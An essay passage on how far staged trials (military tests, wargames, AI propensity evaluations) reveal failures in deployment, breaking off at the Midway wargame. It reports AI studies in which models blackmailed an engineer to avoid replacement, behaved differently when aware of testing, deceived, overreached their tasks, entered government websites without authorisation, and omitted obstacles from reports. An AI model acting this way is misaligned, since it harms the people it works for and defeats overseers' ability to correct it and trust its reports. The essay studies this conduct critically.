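# Can staged demonstrations reveal how autonomous systems fail in deployment?

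## What a staged demonstration is and what it can show

A staged demonstration is a trial in which the organisers arrange the scenario, opponent and scoring in advance. Examples include a missile test on a range, a fleet manoeuvre, a wargame played over a map and a safety test of an AI model. Armed forces, arms makers and AI companies run such trials to find out whether a system is ready for deployment, meaning use with real users, opponents and consequences. It is hard to say how much a trial of any weapon reveals about its failures in deployment. It is harder for an autonomous system, a machine that chooses its own actions after launch, such as a homing weapon, a drone boat or an AI agent.

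In December 2025 the American shipbuilder HII delivered and tested at sea two Watcher boats, small uncrewed interceptors meant for the US Marine Corps. In August 2026 HII announced that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office behind the contract, had recognised the project as a success. According to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026), the testing included contractor demonstrations, government-led assessments of the autonomy, measurements of seakeeping and performance, and runs in degraded environments. In its memorandum, the office judged the boat appropriate for crossing hundreds of miles of contested water on its own, loitering while watching for threats, and then sprinting to intercept a manoeuvring, uncooperative vessel. In HII's press release, which Seapower Magazine published as *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy Successfully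 Passed a Critical* (2026), an executive spoke of "proven, mission-ready autonomous solutions".

We have good reason to think the Watcher can do something like the job in the memorandum, but we don't know how often it would fail at sea in a war. MarineLink's account leaves out how many runs there were, how many failures occurred, who steered the uncooperative vessel, and under what orders. A hired crew that dodges within agreed limits is much easier to handle than an enemy who wants to jam the boat, lure it away or sink it.

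Even combat may not settle the matter quickly. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* that US forces used three Corsairs, Saronic drone boats of similar range and payload, against a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, Iran, in July 2026. The attack followed about two years of Navy testing and other missions. Because the target was stationary, the attack provides little evidence about whether a boat of this class can catch a vessel that is trying to get away.

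### Kinds of trial

Much of what a trial can show depends on who picks the scenario, who plays the opponent and who scores. The usual arrangements are these, though many programmes mix them:

| Kind of trial | Who picks the scenario | Who plays the opponent | Who scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor's show | The maker, or the agency that paid for the system | Often nobody, or a target on an agreed course | The sponsor, before an invited audience |
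| Engineering test | Engineers, working from written requirements | Targets, simulators and the weather | Engineers, against the specification |
| Operational test | A test agency separate from the developer | Troops or targets that imitate a likely enemy | The test agency |
| Field exercise | Commanders and their planning staff | A unit assigned to act as the enemy | Umpires |
| Wargame | A designer, together with the sponsor | Players in a "red cell" | Umpires, a computer model or both |
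| Red-team exercise | The red team, within limits the system's owner sets | The red team | The red team reports; the owner decides what counts |
| Dangerous capability evaluation | The AI developer or an outside evaluator | Usually nobody; the task is the obstacle | An automated grader or human experts |
| Propensity evaluation | The AI developer or an outside evaluator, who builds in a temptation | Simulated users, colleagues or rivals | An automated grader, or people who read the transcripts |

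The sponsor is whoever commissions and pays for a trial and has a stake in its result. In the Watcher's case, HII and the Pentagon both had a stake.

Weapons programmes have traditionally moved from contractor testing to developmental testing (the Pentagon's term for engineering tests) and then to operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) urges programmes to let these stages overlap. In an operational test, ordinary troops use the weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat. None of the activities that MarineLink lists for the Watcher is clearly an operational test.

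The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds a precaution for systems that contain AI. The test agency keeps a set of test data that the developers never see, and this set must include inputs unlike those in the training data. Developers who know the test data can tune a system to it, and the system's score is then no longer evidence of how it handles other inputs. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature, so it gives no procedure for a weapon built around a large language model.

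In field exercises and wargames, the weapons mostly do no real damage, so someone has to decide what each action achieved, which is called adjudication. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a model of warfare in which players' decisions shape events and events shape their decisions. It also warns that the adjudicators can become a dominant player. An umpire's ruling that a torpedo missed, for example, changes the result just as a player's decision does.

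The opposing force, or red team, plays the adversary. In free play, it chooses its own actions and can win. In scripted play, the organisers fix its actions or the outcome, either beforehand or during the trial. Real exercises fall anywhere between the two.

AI developers took the term "red team" from the military by way of computer security. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to the Prussian wargame of the early nineteenth century, where red pieces stood for the enemy. In AI it now usually means a structured search for flaws in a model, often with the developer's cooperation. Majumdar et al. think this is too narrow, because a model that passes when tested alone may still fail in a product, where it interacts with users, data and other software.

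The remaining two kinds are specific to AI. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, while a propensity evaluation tests whether it tends to do something harmful when it has the chance. To test for breaking into computers, for example, a capability evaluator tells the model to break into a practice network and helps it do its best. A propensity evaluator gives the model a routine programming job, leaves someone else's password within reach, and watches whether the model uses it. The capability result is misleading if the evaluator gets less than the model's best effort, and the propensity result is misleading if the model behaves differently because of evaluation awareness, its ability to tell that it is in a test.

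### What autonomy changes

The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, once active, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon's guidebook deals with machines that act physically in the world, so it doesn't cover AI agents that work on computers, but they present the same difficulty, which is that nobody approves each step.

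Testers of a crewed patrol boat assume, without writing it down, that the crew will more or less cope with whatever the trial left out. The Department of Defense guidebook makes this point about operating plans, which leave many things unstated because planners can rely on people to infer them. Software has only what its designers gave it or what it picked up in training. If a drone boat handles an empty sea and a busy harbour, a tester still can't be confident that it will handle a fishing fleet at dusk, because nobody knows how components whose workings can't be inspected will perform in untested scenarios.

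An operator also catches errors. A helmsman who misreads a radar echo will often notice a minute later and turn back. An autonomous boat runs the whole cycle itself. It observes through its sensors, orients by fitting the readings to an internal picture of the world, decides, and acts. A small delay or a badly calibrated sensor at the start can lead to a serious error by the end, and the guidebook warns that a system can fail even when every component works. The tester on the shore sees only the action. Without a record of what the boat detected and which options it weighed, even a success is hard to interpret, because the boat may have done the right thing for a reason that won't hold next time.

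Scoring also gets harder. In the guidebook's example, engineers require a robot arm not to contact objects but also to grasp a tool, which is an object. They then list the objects to avoid, but the list can't include everything that might enter the workspace. The right action depends on circumstances, and an autonomous system is meant to handle circumstances its designers did not foresee. Engineers can easily agree on how to measure a boat's speed and range, but they may not agree on whether the boat chose well. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly cautions that technical measures may not track performance in operations.

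### Three conclusions from a hundred runs

People draw three different conclusions from trials, and each needs different evidence. In a hypothetical trial, a test agency sends a drone boat after a fleeing vessel 100 times. The drone boat intercepts the vessel in 98 runs, but in the other two it loses the vessel behind a fishing boat and chases the fishing boat instead.

An existence finding is the conclusion that a system can fail in a given way, because it did so once. One of the two bad runs is enough. The agency only has to rule out that a quirk of the test caused the failure, such as a dummy fishing boat with a radar reflector that made it look like the target. Wargames can also support existence findings. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had envisaged 42 ships carrying the army across the Channel in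 seven days. In the game only 22 ships were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The UK Ministry of Defence says a wargame can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. The planners could rework the crossing without knowing how likely a late arrival was.

A rate estimate is the conclusion that a system will fail about so often in use. Here the obvious figure is 2 per cent. Chance alone makes it loose: if the runs are independent of one another, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval stretches from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. The larger trouble is the choice of scenarios. Suppose that fishing boats were present in only ten of the 100 runs and that both failures came from those ten. The boat then failed in 20 per cent of the runs with fishing boats and in none of the others. Its failure rate in use is a weighted sum:

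failure rate in use = (share of missions with fishing boats × failure rate with them) + (share without × failure rate without)

The trial gives rough values for the two failure rates, and the one based on ten runs is very rough. It can't show the share of missions in each setting, which depends on where the navy sends the boat. If half of all missions are among fishing boats, the estimated overall failure rate becomes 10 per cent, five times the figure from the trial. If an enemy learns of the weakness and always flees towards the fishing fleet, it becomes 20 per cent.

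An absence claim is the conclusion that a system will not fail in a given way, or will do so only below a stated rate. The two failures refute the claim that the boat will not fail in this way. Suppose the engineers then correct the fault and the boat completes 100 fresh runs without error. A boat with a true failure rate of 3 per cent would still do that about one time in twenty, and testing for rarer failures soon requires an impractical number of runs. More runs of the same scenarios also provide no evidence about a scenario that nobody included. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that the US Naval War College had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it was a surprise except the kamikaze attacks.

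The Watcher's memorandum supports the modest conclusion that the boat can do roughly this job. Calling the boat "mission-ready" goes further, because it implies that failures in service will be rare enough to tolerate. The public accounts contain nothing that would let an outsider check this absence claim.

### Training, experiment and persuasion

An exercise can train people, try out an idea or persuade an audience, and because ships and troops are expensive to assemble, organisers are tempted to do all three at once. These aims can conflict if, for example, the opposing force disables a squadron of drone boats on the first morning of a two-week exercise. The officer in charge of training wants the boats back in play by lunchtime so that the crews can practise for the remaining 13 days. The analyst wants the loss to stand because it is the most valuable result of the exercise. The official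 who hopes to buy 50 more of the boats would prefer that visitors had not seen the loss.

Military writers have long recognized part of this conflict. The UK handbook cites Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College, who advised in 1966 that a game should aim mainly either to give commanders experience or to give them information. The handbook says that a game designed for one purpose may also benefit the other, but adds that trainees need to be free to fail and that too much assessment discourages them from taking risks. An experimenter who scores every move to collect good data may therefore make the players unusually cautious and end up with data that reflect that caution.

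The National Academies reviewed the US Navy's Fleet Battle Experiments and credited them with showing that some new ways of fighting were feasible and with changing the fleet's tactics. Some of the experiments used surrogates or prototypes in place of the eventual equipment. A surrogate can show that a concept might work, but it won't reveal faults specific to the final equipment.

The conflict is sharper when money depends on the result. In the summer of 2026 seven companies began sea trials of larger drone ships for the US Navy, which wants vessels that can travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves with up to 25 tonnes of cargo. Companies that complete the trials receive $15 million and become eligible for production orders. In *Prototype Warfare* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), Josh Richards argues that one prototype can both show whether industry can build what the Navy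 asked for and let sailors discover whether the Navy asked for the right thing. A long voyage serves the first purpose, but the second takes repeated work alongside destroyers, supply ships and Marines, including when communications degrade. If a sailor pushed a prototype until it broke, the Navy would learn a good deal, but the company might lose the $15 million.

A demonstration meant to impress can still produce an unwanted failure. In a 2025 US Navy test that Dawn reported was meant as a showcase, one drone boat ran into another. But a trial that looks like a search for faults may mainly reassure people. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming becomes a performance when the organisation has no process for tracking the problems the team found, fixing them, and checking that the fixes caused no new ones.

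People disagree about how far to trust staged demonstrations. Some think they expose real failures while there is still time to fix them. Others think a demonstration shows only what its designers and sponsors allow. Still others think we can learn how often a system fails only from records of its actual use.

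## The case that staged trials find failures in time to fix them

People who put a lot of trust in staged demonstrations usually begin by arguing that somebody has to be the first to see any given failure. Testers who see it on a range lose a target and perhaps a week, but if a crew first sees it in a war, people may die before anyone knows there is something to fix. Autonomy raises the stakes. A careless helmsman endangers one boat, whereas a software fault affects every boat in a drone fleet at once because they all run the same software.

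They also argue that because one failure is enough to show that a system can fail, the trial doesn't have to resemble ordinary use. Nobody has to know how often the situation comes up, so long as it could. Testers can therefore make trials as artificial as they like, and in an afternoon can stage problems that might take years to arise in ordinary use.

An opponent who wants to win speeds up the search for failures. Suppose that one drone-boat mission in 10,000 combines the conditions under which the software fails. A navy that runs 3,000 missions in peacetime has about a 74 per cent chance of never meeting them. An enemy who works out what they are can produce them repeatedly from the first day of a war. A red team that is free to choose its own tactics looks for such weaknesses before a real enemy does. The red commander did this in Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game in which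 he sank much of the opposing fleet at the start. The weapons maker Anduril has defended its failures in testing on similar grounds.

For a trial to be useful, the organisers must find a failure, believe what they saw, repair the fault, and make sure the repair holds in situations they didn't stage. The record is better on finding failures than on the later steps.

### Carriers and the raid on Pearl Harbor

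Between the world wars, the US Navy tried out its plans and equipment in large manoeuvres called Fleet Problems. The aircraft carrier was new, and nobody had yet fought a battle between carriers. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, the manoeuvre of January 1929 was the first to test a carrier force operating on its own. Officers saw how much such a force could do and how vulnerable it was.

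They saw the vulnerability again in Fleet Problem X, according to a history quoted on the U.S. Naval Institute blog. In twenty minutes, aircraft from the Lexington caught the opposing Blue side's two carriers, and the umpires ruled both ships and all their planes destroyed. The historian compares the episode to the loss of three Japanese carriers at Midway in 1942. Almost every observer concluded that the side that strikes first has a great advantage in carrier warfare, and Fleet Problem XI supported this conclusion.

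No bombs fell on the Blue carriers, so the twenty minutes depended on the umpires' assumptions about how many would have hit and what damage they would have done. Still, the exercise correctly showed that a fleet could lose its carriers almost at once if the enemy found them first. American officers had more than a decade to think about that before they had to fight a carrier battle.

The most famous result came from a joint Army and Navy exercise around Hawaii in February 1932. The U.S. Navy's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 to be held in Hawaii, 1932* (1931) records that the Joint Board, a committee of senior officers from both services, wrote the problem and that the civilian heads of the two departments approved it. The organisers set the attacking Blue force's opening position at more than 500 miles from Pearl Harbor at five in the morning on 6 February. The commanders on each side decided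 what to do from there, so the exercise was close to free play. The U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932) lists raid plans numbered 1, 2A and 4, so Blue's airmen had evidently weighed several ways of attacking. Time's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* reported that the outcome was expected to show how strongly the fleet could attack and how well Hawaii could defend itself.

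Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, who commanded Blue's aircraft, went ahead with the carriers Saratoga and Lexington and launched a surprise attack on Oahu early on Sunday 7 February. The umpires nevertheless played down the danger. American Heritage's *Early Warning* quotes them as finding it "doubtful if air attacks can be launched against Oahu" against strong defending aircraft without endangering the carriers and losing many planes.

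On another Sunday morning, in December 1941, six Japanese carriers attacked Oahu, lost 29 aircraft and escaped undamaged. The umpires' judgement wasn't strictly false, since it assumed a strong air defence and the Japanese caught most of the American planes on the ground. But Yarnell had surprised the defenders too. His exercise had produced an existence finding, that carriers could reach Oahu unexpectedly, and the umpires obscured it with a forecast of the losses in such a raid. They had little basis for the forecast, because no one had yet fought a carrier raid against real guns and fighters.

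The Japanese navy took more interest in Yarnell's raid. American Heritage reports that Japanese observers sent Tokyo a thorough account of it. In 1936 Japan's Navy War College circulated a study that recommended opening a war with a surprise attack if the main American fleet was at Pearl Harbor. Japanese planners might well have had the idea anyway, but if one side discovers a failure in an exercise and doesn't fix it, anyone who was watching can exploit it.

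A defender of staged trials can fairly reply that the exercise worked and the Navy failed to act on it. That is a good defense of exercises, but anyone who makes it concedes that nearly ten years' warning was not enough.

Admiral Nimitz's remark about the Naval War College concerned games played indoors rather than manoeuvres at sea. As quoted in Navy Matters' *War Games* (2013), he stressed how many people had played them and in how many different ways. The remark is good evidence that free-ranging play can show that many different events are possible. It is weaker evidence that the games prepared anyone, because Nimitz was looking back after a victory and didn't count the many imagined events that never took place. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet, so "no surprise" can only mean that somebody had once played something like it. The one exception he made, kamikaze attacks, killed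 thousands of sailors.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

A smaller American trial pitted people against a machine that had to recognise them by itself, whereas the Fleet Problems tested people with new machines. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes the trial in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The machine came from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The programme aimed to give infantry squads a better picture of their surroundings, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

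The engineers spent six days training the system with a team of Marines. According to Business Insider, the Marines then made up a game. They put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and another walked along grinning behind branches from a fir tree.

The system missed the Marines. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* describes the algorithm as one trained to detect humans walking, which would explain the result. For six days it had received examples of people moving normally. A rolling Marine or a box with feet looks different, and the software had no general concept of a person, whereas a human sentry would investigate a walking fir tree even without having seen one before.

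This illustrates the inventive opponent well. A sentry robot might guard a depot for years without meeting anyone in a box, and its record would look excellent until an enemy used one. The Marines found the weakness in a day. They knew what counted as winning, could move however they liked, and had just spent a week watching what the engineers taught the robot.

The story is evidence that the system could fail in this way, but of little else. Scharre got it from a source named Phil rather than from a test report, which matters little for establishing that the failure is possible but would matter a great deal for estimating its rate. Soldiers don't somersault towards sentries at any natural rate, and once an enemy learns that boxes work, it can choose how often to use them.

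Such failures are also hard to repair. The engineers could add pictures of rolling Marines and cardboard boxes to the training data, and the system would presumably catch those Marines, but it might still miss a man under a blanket. A claim that no such failures remain would have to cover every disguise soldiers might think of, and the trial showed that the engineers couldn't think of them all. A commander can still use the finding without a software repair by posting a human sentry alongside the robot.

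### Blackmail in a fictional company

AI developers now stage similar searches for models that act as agents, and the best-known example is a propensity evaluation. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent deliberately harms the organisation it works for. In the main scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email reads that the company is going to take it offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The experimenters then watched whether the model would use the affair to stop the replacement.

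The experiments covered 16 models from several developers, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets to a competitor when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates for five of the models: 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", a model could let a company executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

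When the experimenters had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed much more often in runs where it stated that the situation was real than in runs where it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it treated the scenario as fiction. It also means that evaluation awareness could make a model look safer in a test than it is. Neither point is conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation is imperfect evidence of what drives its behaviour.

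The sharpest criticism came a few weeks later from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's makers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts produced striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

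In the same way, Summerfield and colleagues argue, people who write a scenario can draw out the behaviour they are looking for. They point out that Anthropic acknowledges this about the blackmail story in its supplementary material, where it says it closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. We don't know whether the model would have done the same in a less contrived setting. So the experiment shows that models can produce this behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how prone they are to it or how common it would be in the real world.

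Critics also question why the model sent the threat. If a story supplies a goal, an obstacle and only one way around the obstacle, a model that takes it may be following what it reads as an instruction. Experimenters need a control condition to distinguish this from scheming. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend dessert A but adds that dessert B is better. If the model wavers, nobody is alarmed, because its instructions conflict. A model that wavers between finishing its maths problems and shutting itself down may be showing no more than that, but the cover story makes it look like self-preservation. They also compare the model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how the actor behaves at home.

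Comparing the models to actors understates the danger in one respect. An actor has no access to the audience's email, but an agent that played a blackmailer while connected to a real mailbox would send the engineer a real threat, however we describe its state of mind. The criticism is much stronger against the numbers. The 96 per cent is a rate inside one story, and to get a failure rate in use we would have to multiply it by the share of deployments that resemble the story. If that share were one in a thousand, the scenario would add about one case of blackmail per thousand deployments, but the experiment doesn't show whether the share is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million.

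The Marines' somersaults were as contrived as Anthropic's blackmail scenario, but hardly anyone objects to them. I think there are two reasons. First, an enemy has a motive to do strange things to a sentry robot, while nobody in an ordinary office, except perhaps a saboteur, is trying to present an AI model with an affair, a planned replacement and a deadline. Second, the robot could have succeeded by raising the alarm at the box, while Anthropic's story gave the model few ways to protect its goal without doing harm. The model could still have accepted its replacement, and in a minority of runs the models did refrain from blackmail.

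Anthropic defends such experiments as a way to make vague worries specific enough to work on. In a 2026 follow-up on its Alignment Science blog, it describes the aim as finding "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". Once an experiment has shown an agent altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript or coaching a human proxy, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. This defence supports experiments that show a failure can happen, even if the scenario is uncommon. The two sides are closer on this point than the tone of the dispute suggests. Summerfield and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment in which a model traded on inside information and lied about it. The researchers who ran it called their single example an existence proof and declined to say how likely the behaviour was in practice.

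The remaining disagreement matters for repair, because a developer who doesn't know why a model blackmailed someone can still train it not to, but the training may remove only that symptom. Later results are somewhat encouraging. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 was Anthropic's first model family to undergo an alignment assessment during training, and that agentic misalignment was among the problems found. Anthropic then changed its training data and methods. According to The Jerusalem Post, every new Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has avoided blackmail in the test. Teaching the principles behind good conduct together with examples of it worked better than examples alone, which gives some reason to hope that the models learned more than just to avoid blackmail.

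This is the clearest case so far of people staging a failure, taking it seriously and reducing it. It still doesn't support the claim that newer models won't blackmail anyone. The scenario became famous, so developers know exactly what to train against, and later models' training data may well include descriptions of it. The Pentagon keeps test data from developers to avoid this problem. Anthropic found the altered records and hidden code changes only by exploring a wider range of simulated deployments, after the original blackmail test was solved or nearly solved. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company still treats agentic misalignment as an open problem.

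### The model OpenAI held back

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and described the blackmail in the documentation. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the reason was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model did worse than its predecessor on an evaluation of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and on another of whether it reported its actions properly. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond its task without checking back for directions. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry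 faces pressure* (2026), the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this benefit against unauthorised behaviour.

For supporters of staged trials, this is close to the ideal case. OpenAI's staff found the failures before any customer did, and the company gave up a launch because of them. It had also ensured in advance that a bad result would have consequences. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff may use it.

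The tests support the conclusions that both kinds of misconduct can occur and that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model before it under the same test conditions. They don't establish how often it would misbehave in deployment, or even that it would do worse there than the earlier model, because a model can do worse on test tasks and still do better on the tasks users bring. NPR gives no scores, so an outsider can't tell how large the difference was. Since the model never went into general use, we won't find out how often it would have deceived its users, or whether keeping it out of general use prevented serious harm.

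OpenAI didn't need to know this to make a reasonable decision. A company needs to conclude that serious misconduct will be rare enough to tolerate before it releases a model, but good reason to doubt that is enough to hold the model back, and two worse results provided it. Staged trials are therefore much better suited to stopping a release than to justifying one.

It is less clear that staging alone led OpenAI to find the failure in time. *Path to Astra* says that the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that it strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. NPR reports that, a week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation.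 So OpenAI had already seen overreach outside the test when it was testing for it with stricter standards. The trial caught the failure in this model early, but real incidents had helped OpenAI learn what to look for and how much to worry about it.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but this was also only a partial success. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This closely resembles one of the faults for which the company had held back GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a regression.

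## The case that demonstrations show what their designers and sponsors allow

The Marines beat DARPA's robot because nobody had required them to walk upright. People who distrust staged demonstrations accept that such a trial finds real failures, but they worry about trials in which someone with a stake in the result picks the disguises, or rules afterwards that hiding in a box doesn't count. If a demonstration finds no failures, an outsider usually can't tell whether there were few to find or the organisers' setup kept them from appearing.

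Much of the evidence for this view comes from professional wargamers, who have written about how their own games go wrong. Robert Rubel, a former naval aviator who ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, warned in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that amateurs and con artists can produce large, expensive games that look successful but are worthless. He argued that the profession had no agreed way to identify such games, so organisational politics too often decided whether a prominent game had succeeded. He didn't claim that most games were worthless.

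### Rubel's list and what replaced it

In 2003 Rubel wrote a short essay on how the American armed forces misuse wargames. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) printed the essay and built on it in *Wargame Pathologies*, a paper from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA). They counted five broad types of pathology in the essay, where a pathology is anything that stops a game from meeting its objectives.

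Rubel began with discussions that people mislabel as wargames. Wargamers call these BOGSATs, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". A reader can spot one from its report, which describes what people said rather than what happened in the game. Sometimes these discussions happen because nobody set clear objectives, but Rubel thought some sponsors preferred them because they could work out the results beforehand and choose who would discuss them.

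Rubel next described the "hand wave", in which an umpire lets something happen that nobody has shown to be possible, such as a Marine brigade joining up with its stored equipment at sea. This is legitimate in a game about future forces if someone writes the assumption down; otherwise it can appear in the report as if it were a result. Rubel also described analysts who guess why players acted as they did, and umpires who run out of time, skip several days of the war and in effect make the players' decisions for them.

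His most telling example was a fault in a computer model. Years earlier, the college had used a RAND simulation to judge the moves in a large student game, and the officers commanding the friendly side's aircraft kept complaining about their results. The staff found that the program gave those aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, because that part of the code was written before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use. They found the error because it hurt players who could complain. If the program had made the same aircraft four times too effective, the commanders would probably have been content.

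Stephen Downes-Martin, a colleague at the college, expanded the list fourfold, and further discussion brought it to 21 pathologies in five groups, although the printed version has only 20 entries:

| Group | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | The event isn't a game, has no clear objectives, has objectives unconnected to the play, or has objectives that no game could meet |
| Politics | The outcome is settled beforehand; players avoid risks their service would frown on, resent the game or lack the qualifications for their roles |
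| Design | The mechanics distract from the objectives; players don't know the equipment or concept under study; the scenario ignores political limits or consequences |
| Assessment | Umpires simplify too much, or wave things through without a record |
| Analysis | Organisers announce that the game "validated the concept", reject awkward conclusions, stop at the first quick report, or never ask the players for their reasons |

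Weuve and colleagues thought they had made progress but were unhappy with their method. They had compiled their list of failures by remembering games that went wrong and extrapolating from those, so it had no theoretical basis. Such a list can include only failures that somebody noticed, which excludes a successful deception, and it gives a designer no guidance on where else to look.

They therefore started again from the parts that every game has. A literature search for a theory of game design was "somewhat futile", so they adapted a description by Peter Perla, one of the paper's authors, and arrived at ten elements: objectives, scenario, database, models, rules, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and audience. For each element, they set out what it does in the game, how it can fail, and what the designer should ask. They called the method Game Element Analysis. A designer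 who works through all ten at least has to consider parts of the game that no one remembers going wrong.

Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, and they accept that winning support for a doctrine can be a legitimate objective. If a sponsor stages a game to sell a weapon and the weapon sells, the game could therefore count as healthy. They acknowledge that a healthy game can have harmful side effects. But an outsider who wants to know how the weapon will fail needs to ask what the sponsor wanted from the game before asking whether it worked.

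### Superiors, senior players and sponsors

In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) names three kinds of senior people who interfere with wargames: the game director's own superiors, the senior players who lead the teams, and the sponsor. They have a conflict of interest, and few are experts in game design. Those who once were have usually spent years managing other people. He borrows three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. He argues that all three may be present in any important wargame.

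Sponsors cause most of the problems at the design stage. Some have already settled on an answer and want a game that will support it. Others leave the planning to their staff and then overrule them late in the process. A sponsor's staff once told Downes-Martin what their boss's highest priority was. He refused to continue until he had met the boss, who flatly contradicted them.

During play, superiors and senior players do more of the damage. In one major game, he watched a senior leader in the director's chain of command join the sponsor's representative in changing the design halfway through, over the director's objections. The sponsor lost information it needed, and nobody could compare play before and after the change. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play and seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had commissioned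 it.

The 2014 article has less about interference after play ends, but other wargamers have written about it. Rubel described a military organisation that pooled the results of many games and gave more weight to recurring findings. Because the same senior experts made the same comments in game after game, their opinions looked like well-supported findings. He also wanted the people who ran a game to report its results directly to the heads of sponsoring organisations, before those leaders' staffs could sanitise them.

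Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, asked eight experienced wargamers how they would build a game to deceive a decision-maker. The wargamers suggested collecting data unevenly, leaving inconvenient moves out of the report, using secrecy rules to keep information from analysts, and keeping the decision-maker away until the final briefing.

Downes-Martin's main remedy is a long first interview with the sponsor, in person. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why, why they don't have it already, and when they are due to move to another post. Answers to the third question tend to reveal hidden agendas and earlier failed attempts. The director then writes one to three pages of objectives for the sponsor to sign, and recruits only senior players who agree to play the game as designed. If someone insists on a change during play, the director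 should stop the game, explain the likely harm, and make the change only on a direct order from above. The report should then record who wanted the change and what effect it had. The 2017 group adds that sponsors can play the enemy but shouldn't lead the friendly side or act as umpires, and that outside reviewers with real power should examine the design and the data.

These remedies are hard for the director, who has to stand up to the people who control their career. Downes-Martin recognizes this and would like the director's funding to be outside the sponsor's control. His stories are also hard to check, since he names neither the games nor the officers, and the 2017 list came from an exercise in imagination. Together, the stories and the list are good evidence that senior people can spoil a game in these ways, but like the Marines' cardboard box, they don't show how often it happens.

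### The game before Midway

The most famous spoiled wargame took place aboard the Japanese battleship Yamato in early May 1942. Admiral Yamamoto planned to seize Midway, a small American-held atoll, and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. His officers played through the operation over about four days. The chief umpire, Rear Admiral Ugaki, was Yamamoto's chief of staff, so he was judging a plan that his own commander wanted approved.

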